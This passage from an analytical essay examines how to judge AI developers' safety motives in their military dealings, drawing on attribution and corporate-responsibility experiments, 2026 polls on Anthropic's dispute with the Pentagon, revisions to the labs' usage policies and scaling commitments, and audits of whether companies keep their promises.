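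Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro study in 1995 and also asked participants how many people would comply with such instructions. The average estimate was 85%. Walker and colleagues report that, given the participants' assumptions, their judgments of the author were consistent with sound probabilistic reasoning. This supports the participants' logic, but it doesn't show that their assumptions were correct. Walker and colleagues also chose the numbers in their model to reproduce the general pattern, without trying to fit the exact ratings. Nobody could check the original students' answers against the truth, because Jones and Harris had invented the author.

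When people judge an AI developer, the more likely error is to misjudge the pressure it is under. Outsiders may never hear about a threat that an official makes in a meeting, whereas the Duke students could read the instruction at the top of the page.

In February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, people explained AI companies' conduct by both character and circumstances. The Pentagon attacked Amodei's character (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Amodei also appealed to character, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI instead pointed to circumstances in an open letter, which accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's "fear that the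 other will give in". If they were right, a rival's decision to sign with the Pentagon is weaker evidence about its values than it appears.

### When good works look suspicious

AI labs publicise their safety work while selling to militaries. The closest well-studied comparison is a company that supports a good cause and hopes to gain from it. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested whether such a company should admit what it stands to gain. According to *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003), 160 students read about unnamed companies selling baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. In one scenario, a software company paid its employees to teach computer skills. Some students read only that the company hoped to relieve a social problem, while others read that it also hoped to expand the market for its products.

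When the company's interest was obvious, students rated the company lower if it kept quiet about that interest, and admitting the interest did no apparent harm. Students who had not noticed the interest themselves gave lower ratings to companies that admitted it.

A defence contract obviously brings in money, so a lab that talks only about protecting democracy will probably arouse more suspicion than one that also mentions the revenue. But a lab loses almost nothing by admitting an obvious benefit, and one with good public relations advice would do so whatever its motives, so the admission is a poor reason to trust the rest of what the lab says.

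Observers can also credit a company with several motives at once. Pam Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr found in *Building Corporate Associations* (2006) that consumers responded well to good works they attributed to the company's values or to ordinary strategic aims such as keeping customers. They responded badly when they thought the company was exploiting the cause or merely giving in to pressure from stakeholders.

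When people suspect a company's motives for a good deed, they can think less of the company than if it had done nothing. In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) told 128 students about an invented Belgian cigarette maker. Some students read that it supported cancer charities, which are closely related to the harm its products do, and others read that it supported environmental charities. They learned this from either the company's advertising or an independent monitor. A control group read nothing about charitable support. A second experiment, with 124 students, used Exxon, so the environment was the related cause and cancer the unrelated one. The independent source in that experiment was a newspaper. Students rated the company from 1 to 7.

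| What the students read | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about good works | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, from the company's advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from the company's advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Both companies got worse ratings when they advertised their support for a related cause than when the students heard nothing. Ratings improved when the cause was unrelated and the students heard about the support from an independent source. The other two combinations made no reliable difference. In every version the students were nearly certain that the company wanted to improve its image, with averages above 6.5 out of 7. They seem to have taken that motive for granted and considered whether the company also cared about the cause.

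These results suggest that people will be especially cynical about an AI developer's safety research, because it is related to the developer's business and the public hears about much of it from the developer. Some of that cynicism is reasonable, since a company that pays for advertising plainly wants the credit. But a lab that sincerely wanted to make AI safer would publicise its methods too, so that other labs could use them.

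Yoon and colleagues found that a company could overcome the suspicion by giving much more to charity than it spent on advertising the gift. In their third experiment, 139 students read about a company that advertised its support for cancer charities. The company made either cigarettes or nicotine patches. When the cigarette maker gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on advertising, its rating rose from 3.27 to 4.17. When the two sums were reversed, its rating fell to 1.63. The patch maker started with a good reputation, but its rating also fell, from 5.65 to 4.21, when it spent more on advertising than on the charities.

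The students sensibly treated a gift of almost nine times the advertising budget as a costly signal. If outsiders could get the figures, they could similarly compare what a lab spends on safeguards with what it spends on promoting them.

These experiments measure what observers believe about a company, but they seldom provide a way to check whether the belief is true. The Belgian cigarette maker was fictional, so it had no real motives, and the researchers told the students afterwards that the information about Exxon was incorrect. The students also rated each company before answering questions about its sincerity, so dislike of the company may have caused some of their doubts about its motives. Yoon and colleagues deliberately used stark contrasts, which real companies rarely present.

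Suspicion can also make people judge more carefully. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Steven Fein, James Hilton and others, in which people with a reason to suspect an ulterior motive considered several explanations and were less likely to take behaviour at face value. The same caution would have helped the readers of the Castro essays. Suspicion becomes a problem when people find one selfish motive and stop considering other explanations.

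### Party loyalty in the 2026 polls

People's own loyalties can affect how they judge someone else's motives. In the second Castro experiment, seven students read a pro-Castro speech that a debater had been ordered to give, without first writing one themselves. Their estimates of the debater's attitude had a correlation of 0.93 with their own attitudes to Castro. Jones and Harris suggested that people fall back on their own views when the behaviour and the circumstances support different conclusions. The group was very small, and the third experiment gave only mixed support. But the finding is relevant to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, where people had to interpret conduct under pressure.

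The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had Morning Consult survey 1,976 American adults on February 25, 2026, the day before Amodei's public refusal. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants to use them differently. Agreement was similar across parties, at 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans.

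Democrats and Republicans were further apart on the dispute itself. Among people who had heard of it, 57% of Democrats but 39% of Republicans thought penalising Anthropic was "government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent". Another 44% of those Republicans chose the alternative answer, that it was necessary for national security. Of all adults, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute.

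Two weeks later, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (Change Research, 2026) found a far wider split. The polling firm surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from March 8 to 12. Respondents read that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% with Hegseth and the department, and 21% were unsure. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research describes support for Anthropic as holding "across party lines", which seems inconsistent with the Republican figures.

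The gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for Anthropic's side was therefore 18 points in February and 64 in March. The whole increase can't be attributed to party loyalty, because the two firms surveyed different populations and asked different questions, and between the surveys Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon had excluded it and the company had sued. Still, the March question named a member of Trump's cabinet, which gave voters an easy way to choose a side without knowing much about the dispute. It also gave a reason for Anthropic's limits that reflected well on the company, so it was a poor test of whether voters would have believed this was its motive without being prompted.

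Neither poll's published results include what people thought Anthropic's motive was. A voter could think that Amodei was posturing and still want companies to set limits, or think that he was entirely sincere and still side with Hegseth. Some of the comments Change Research collected are at least compatible with the second position. One man objected that Anthropic had accepted $200 million of public money and could not decide afterwards how the government used the technology. His argument is about who should have the final say, and its strength doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

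Someone who wants to judge the motive can test whether party loyalty is affecting their judgment by imagining that a president of the other party had made the same demand. If that changes whether the refusal looks arrogant, their view of the company probably depends a lot on their view of the government.

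## Published statements and how they have changed

AI developers publish their reasons for selling to armed forces, so outsiders can read them without a leak or a lawsuit. But a press release about protecting democracy is as easy to write when it is false as when it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If a safety-led company and a purely commercial one are about equally likely to publish a statement, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it is little evidence of the company's motives.

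A claim that is as easy to make falsely as truthfully can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Cyclists usually signal their turns truthfully, because a false signal could get them hit by a car. A lab that wants the public to trust it with military work lacks that incentive to be truthful, because a careless lab gains as much from the public's trust as a careful one does.

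A lab's statement is better evidence of its motives if it came before the deal it explains, because the lab can tailor a later reason to whatever it agreed to. The statement also has to be specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach, and a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for that. Even a specific promise made in advance is weak evidence if the lab can delete it without consequence when it becomes inconvenient.

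### Four safety reasons and what they predict

Anthropic's main reason for selling to militaries is that democracies need a military advantage. Amodei wrote in February 2026 of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". This reason limits how the AI can be used as well as who can buy it. He also called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", according to City AM's *AI safety row deepens as Anthropic risks losing Pentagon deal*. Wanting democracy to survive gives a lab a reason to refuse when a democratic government asks for help spying on its own citizens, which only wanting the United States to be stronger would not.

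European companies add little to the comparison. The German company Helsing also says it works to protect democracies, but its founders set it up in 2021 to build AI for defence, so it had no civilian pledge to abandon. The French developer Mistral is more like the American labs, and it announced a partnership with Helsing in 2025. But unlike Anthropic, Mistral has not made the dangers of AI central to its public identity.

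OpenAI defends its classified deal partly by saying that it is a careful supplier. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic’s". This claim is more useful than most of its kind because anyone who obtained both contracts could check it. OpenAI also said that it would not supply a version with the guardrails off. It reportedly finalised the deal on February 27, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. Anthropic, which lost the work, had just refused to loosen its limits. If OpenAI's limits are weaker in practice, the Pentagon switched to a less careful supplier.

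Companies also argue that they must work with militaries to influence how they use AI. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. A company would do that if it wanted better norms, but also if it feared that a rival might undercut it. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described working with governments as "essential" to a safe transition to far more powerful AI. Outsiders struggle to test such claims, because most of the influence would happen in private and a company can always say that the military would have behaved worse without it. But they can check which side moved closer to the other's rules.

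The remaining argument is that lawful defence is a public good. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that language models could help track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. He said the countries using the models were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully. In 2024 Anthropic gave the example of advance warning of military activity, "opening a window for diplomacy". These benefits may be real, but they come from reducing the harm that terrorists and foreign armies do, not harm from AI, so a company that cared only about them would be public-spirited but would not have a safety motive.

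| Stated reason | Customers and terms to expect | When the company should leave | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies must keep a military lead | Democracies and their allies; few limits, except on uses that damage democracy | Rivals agree to verified limits, or the customer stops being democratic | Selling to autocracies, or giving them the same model |
| A careful supplier displaces a careless one | Armies that would otherwise buy from a careless rival; tighter terms than the rival's | The customer insists on the rival's terms | Accepting terms that a more careful company refused |
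| Presence gives influence over norms | Customers whose practice others copy; a role in advice and training | The customer keeps ignoring the advice | The company's rules keep moving towards the customer's |
| Lawful defence is a public good | Any government that keeps to the law; no limits beyond the law | The customer breaks the law | Staying after a court finds the use illegal |

When a company gives all four reasons, we can predict very little about what it will do, because the reasons can justify very different decisions. It can cite military advantage if it accepts an army's terms without limits, call itself the careful supplier if it insists on limits, and say it is improving norms from the inside if it stays in a bad contract. We learn more when a company says in advance what would make it leave. Amodei did this the day before the Pentagon's deadline, when he said that Anthropic would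 rather stop working with the department than allow either of the two uses it had ruled out.

### From bans to exceptions

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted "military and warfare". The Intercept revealed the deletion in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

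OpenAI first explained that it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, then said it also wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission. It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it was "not clear" whether the old ban allowed this work.

Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said that replacing "military" with "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not directly help develop weapons.

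The DARPA work is a good reason for some change, because a ban on warfare probably shouldn't stop anyone from repairing insecure software. But OpenAI removed the whole ban when an exception for cyber defence would have been enough. Its spokesperson also declined to tell The Intercept whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. The old ban may not have meant much either, since OpenAI wouldn't say in 2023 whether it would enforce it.

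In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its general restrictions for selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as work against human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. All other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons", censorship and malicious cyber operations.

By February 2026, Anthropic was insisting on only two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. A limit on fully autonomous weapons is much narrower than one on designing or using any weapon. Anthropic may have had good reasons to narrow it. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers whenever it judges this acceptable, so it can relax a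 limit in successive contracts without changing its public policy.

Anthropic's surveillance limit predates the 2026 dispute. It was already frustrating law enforcement agencies and annoying the Trump administration when Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* appeared. Gizmodo thought the company was trying to "carve out a spot as the Good Guy", which would be a commercial reason to keep the limit.

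Meta had much less control over its customers because it publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run them. Its terms nevertheless prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested, built a version called Defense Llama for tasks such as planning military operations, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

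Clegg argued that the world would settle on an open-source standard for AI whether or not the United States took part, so it was better for that standard to be American than Chinese. In Fortune's (2024) view, Meta was mainly trying to establish its own version of open-source AI as the correct one. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* treated the announcement as a show of patriotism after news that the Chinese military had used Llama.

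A changed threat explains Meta's decision fairly well. Its ban on military use restrained American contractors, who respect licences, but had not stopped researchers in China. Once that was public, keeping the ban would have disadvantaged only the Americans. But if Meta wanted democracies to keep a military lead, giving the model to everyone was an odd choice. Clegg's answer is a case for spreading Llama as widely as possible, which Meta would want for business reasons anyway.

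Google's pledge was the most specific of these statements. In 2018, after staff protests, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. It then promised not to pursue surveillance technology that violated accepted norms, or technology whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It dropped these promises on February 4, 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* introduced new principles, under which the company assesses "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" and stays consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders can hardly tell whether Google has weighed benefits against risks honestly, though they might have noticed if it had built a weapon.

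Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that other bodies had since published common standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. These are reasons to reconsider national security work, but they do little to explain why Google needed to drop the surveillance promise. The announcement did not mention the old promises, and when the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, Google (2026) said that it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", a phrase that does not identify anything it had learned.

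Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement's passage on competition. Within ten days, he warned in an interview for Axios' *AI+* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. A person can consistently dislike a race and want to win it, but his warning means that competition alone is not a safety reason for dropping a limit. Google would also need to show that its participation makes the race less dangerous.

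### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The promise was about building AI and did not mention militaries, but Anthropic's decision to drop it shows how the company treats a promise that becomes hard to keep, and its reason for doing so resembles the usual argument for military sales.

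Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with comparable models has adequate safeguards and it has not yet matched them.

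Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company probably could not achieve the strongest security measures alone.

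The old promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They explain that before the 2026 change, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any safeguards already in place.

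Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the old policy gave staff a bad incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because otherwise the company might have to stop work for years. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he felt pressure to reach that conclusion.

Karnofsky also considers the objection that regulators will now dismiss the industry-wide recommendations as "just cheap talk" because Anthropic won't follow them alone. He largely accepts the premise, since he thinks no leading AI company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway. If he is right, the original promise was closer to cheap talk than many readers realised.

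Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the promise, and that Anthropic benefited when senior employees gave the impression it was binding. He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each change to a commitment on its merits, without presuming that a company which loosens one has behaved dishonourably. Mowshowitz replies that public anger enforced the commitments. Mowshowitz's point is stronger for judging motives, because if nobody minds when a company withdraws a promise, any company can make one, and the promise is no longer evidence of its motives. Karnofsky is right, though, that a company that cannot easily withdraw a promise may get stuck with a bad one.

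Anthropic makes this policy harder to change than an ordinary web page. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some board members, and the company publishes a record of what changed. Even so, Anthropic says it had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

Either a safety-led company that thinks it is useless to pause alone or a commercial company that wants to escape a burdensome promise could have made the revision. Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms two days later is more revealing, because Anthropic's argument about competitors would also have justified accepting them. Other labs were ready to supply the same uses. He may have thought that ruling out two uses was a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, or that Anthropic should not take part in those uses whatever its rivals did. The phrase "cannot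 in good conscience" suggests the second reason. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for the refusal, and said he had more hope for a stand that a lab takes now than for one it promises to take later.

### What the timing of a revision reveals

A company may revise a promise because it has learned something, because the threat has changed, or because the promise has begun to limit its business. If it learned something, it should be able to say what, and it should change only the rules that the discovery affects. If the threat changed, the revision should follow some outside event, and the company should be willing to restore the rule if the danger passes. If the company is acting opportunistically, it will tend to revise when a customer or a new government makes it profitable, and will often remove more than the stated reason requires.

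Google changed its principles a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growing foreign competition was bound to make Google drop the pledge within a three-year period, with every month equally likely. The chance of that happening in the month after the inauguration is 1 in 36. If Google wanted to please the new administration, the chance might be 1 in 4. The likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of opportunism.

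That is too high, because nobody chose the inauguration as the test in advance. Kollewe (2025), in *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons*, noted that Google also made the change just before it reported disappointing earnings. Other months would have had their own suspicious events. If six of the 36 months contained such an event, an innocent revision had a 1 in 6 chance of looking suspicious. If an opportunistic revision had a 1 in 2 chance, the ratio falls to 3. Google also announced the change alongside its annual report on responsible AI, which is an ordinary occasion for updating principles.

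Anthropic's revision is dated February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei and military officials threatened to exclude the company, as O'Brien and Toropin reported. But the new policy gave the Pentagon nothing it was demanding, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which suggests that the dispute didn't prompt the revision. It could still have affected the final date, since Mowshowitz was told that the board had approved the policy only "very recently". Dated drafts would be better evidence than Karnofsky's recollection, since he is defending his own work.

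Anthropic's explanation partly passes the test for new information. The company described what it had learned about ambiguous tests, and Karnofsky wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after strengthening its safeguards against biological weapons. The political explanation is weaker, because Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Anthropic does better on the test for a changed threat, since it named the conditions under which it would again delay a model, while Google named none for restoring its pledge.

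OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules for military or intelligence customers between January 2024 and February 2025. A threat that worried all four would explain the timing, but so would a growing military market, or companies copying one another. The direction of the changes is a little more informative, because companies that were learning how well their models worked in military settings should sometimes have found a reason to tighten their rules.

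OpenAI tightened its terms once, on March 2, 2026, three days after finalising a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". It announced new contract language against domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The speed of the correction suggests that OpenAI had not examined the first version carefully enough, even though it presents itself as the careful supplier. But the Pentagon accepted tighter terms at OpenAI's request, which is what we would expect if the argument about influence over norms is right.

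## Audits of whether AI companies keep their promises

Critics of an AI developer usually cite a promise it broke and defenders cite one it kept, and at a large company both sides can find plenty of examples. An audit leaves less room for picking examples because the auditor decides which promises count and how to score them, then applies the same rules to every company.

Researchers first turn a company's statements into questions with definite answers, such as whether it lets outside experts test a model before release. They then code the company's conduct by sorting it into a few categories with written definitions, and compare the results with what the company said. At least two people should code some of the material separately, because otherwise the result may reflect only one reader's opinion of the company.

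Two coders who guessed would still agree some of the time, so researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is how much the coders disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

### Two studies of oil companies

Supran and Oreskes compared what ExxonMobil told different audiences in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They coded 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as conference papers and speeches, and 36 "advertorials" (advertisements in the style of opinion pieces) from *The New York Times*. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, expressed doubt, did both or took no position. Both researchers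 separately coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them, with a reliability coefficient (alpha) of 0.85.

Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Of all the advertorials, 64% suggested that the problem was too hard or too expensive to solve, compared with 9% of the internal documents and 3% of the peer-reviewed publications.

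A scientist in 1982 had good reason to be unsure about global warming. Supran and Oreskes therefore excused doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts that humans caused it in documents from 1995 or earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, first reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995. The allowance greatly changes the figures for internal documents, because nearly all of them predate the 1990 report. Without it, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61% combined acknowledgment with doubt. Those figures still differ greatly from the ones for the advertorials, but the headline figure of 80% depends on a judgment about what the company could reasonably have doubted.

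ExxonMobil denied suppressing climate research. Supran and Oreskes agreed, since its scientists had contributed to the field, but they concluded that the company had misled the public. ExxonMobil also objected that they had blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate firms until 1999. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched a larger set of 1,448 advertisements and found that Mobil had taken part in mainstream climate research while its advertorials challenged the science. They also found that advertorials expressing doubt about the science continued after the merger. An audit of Google would face a similar objection, because Demis Hassabis, who warns about an AI race, runs Google DeepMind, while a different part of the company, Google Public Sector, holds the Pentagon contract.

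In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) compared the four companies' words with their actions and spending from 2009 to 2020. They counted how often 39 keywords appeared in annual reports to measure how much each company talked about climate change and clean energy. They then scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosure and 11 for actions. A company got +1 for a pledge or action that supported the move to clean energy, −1 for one that contradicted it, and 0 if they found no evidence either way. Finally, they examined financial data, including oil and gas production and spending on clean energy.

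Shell's reports mentioned low-carbon energy 59 times in 2009 and 503 times in 2020, and BP's mentions of a business transition rose from 50 to 418. Pledges also increased, but actions lagged behind them in most years. In 2019 BP pledged to shift investment away from fossil fuels, yet it added 58,000 square kilometres of new exploration area the same year. Shell promised to spend $1–2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020 but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. From 2010 to late 2018, clean energy made up just over 2% of BP's capital spending, 1.3% of Shell's and about 0.2% of Chevron's and ExxonMobil's. Li and colleagues concluded that accusations of greenwashing were well-founded.

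The size of the gap between promises and conduct is a poor way to rank companies, because a company that promises nothing has no gap. BP made by far the most pledges and often failed to meet them, but it also devoted the largest share of its spending to clean energy. xAI gave no safety reason for its Pentagon award, so an audit of broken safety promises could make it look better than Anthropic or OpenAI. An auditor should report the conduct itself alongside the gap.

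A company can also get good results for reasons unrelated to its promises. ExxonMobil was the only one of the four whose oil and gas production fell consistently, from about 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020. But it explicitly opposed cutting production for the sake of the climate, and Li and colleagues attributed the fall to the market.

### The White House commitments

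In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 indicators. One is whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. A company scored 1 if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise.

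OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. xAI has no score because it had not signed.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangers ("red-teaming") | 100% | 100% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing safety information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 53% |
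| Protecting model weights from theft | 67% | 67% | 33% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Reporting capabilities, limits and risks | 71% | 100% | 86% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 35% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **83%** | **80%** | **77%** | **53%** |

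OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator. The order reverses if we leave out the last commitment, which covers matters such as cancer detection and worker training and has little to do with preventing harm from AI. Anthropic then meets 24 of the remaining 27 indicators (89%) and OpenAI meets 23 (85%). Both rankings are correct, but someone interested in safety motives has a reason to prefer the second.

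The highest average is also misleading. Half the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of these got a full score for marking such content because they had nothing to mark. The paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and a full score in the detailed results.

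The scoring involved a lot of judgment. Two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Since companies met about half of the indicators, two people scoring at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Correcting for that gives an alpha of roughly 0.5, far below the 0.85 in the ExxonMobil study. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a promise to "protect children". They also refined their criteria as they went through the evidence.

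A company that scored 0 may have kept its promise without publishing any proof, and with security measures it may have had good reason not to publish any. A company could also score 1 despite bad conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even where the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

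Some companies had already said that they met the commitments. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they gave points for information sharing only when it went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that other companies follow the example of Anthropic, which published a page matching each of its commitments to what it has done. Such a page makes an audit easier, although the company still chooses what to put on it.

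Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what any company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company would do that anyway to attract customers. Keeping that promise is therefore little evidence of a safety motive. Paying outsiders to find flaws is better evidence, since it costs money and produces embarrassing results. But it also protects the product, so a company with commercial motives might still pay for it.

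None of the eight commitments was about selling to armed forces. OpenAI's and Anthropic's high scores are therefore some evidence that these companies keep their safety promises in general, but very little evidence of how they treat a military customer.

### The AI Safety Index on military use

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers military use. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 points, where an A is worth 4), ahead of OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). xAI got an F (0.65) and did not return the institute's questionnaire, though it had done so for earlier editions.

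This edition adds an indicator for military use. It covers how far a company supplies AI for purposes such as targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company's policies, safeguards and transparency for that work. Military use has no separate grade. It is one of nine indicators in an area called "current harms", along with others such as privacy, watermarking and performance on safety tests. Anthropic got a B− in that area, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI got an F.

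The overall grade is almost useless for judging military sales. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, but if they had weighted them equally, military use would account for 1/54 of the grade. Improving a company's military record from an F to an A would then add only about 0.07 points, compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

The reviewers' comments are more useful. They treated the industry's turn towards military work as an emerging harm and criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They mentioned a reported link between its models and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic is the only company the institute specifically advised to strengthen its safeguards for military use. That could mean its safeguards were the most worrying, or publicity about its role in the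 war may just have given reviewers more to criticise. There is much less evidence about what xAI's customers do with Grok.

Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, but he has said that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. If the facts are as he described them, Anthropic kept its promise about fully autonomous weapons. But the reviewers were asking whether the company's military work was responsible, and a company can keep a narrow promise while contributing to terrible harm. Amodei's answer does little to show that the limit was strict enough.

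The index as a whole likewise measures companies against the panel's standards as well as their own promises. On one indicator, for example, a company loses credit if it did not endorse a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, even if the company never promised to support such a ban.

### Safety conduct outside military sales

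A company with a real safety motive should show it in decisions unrelated to the military. How it tests models and decides whether to release them is a useful cross-check, because patriotism and the wish to please the Pentagon explain much less of this behavior.

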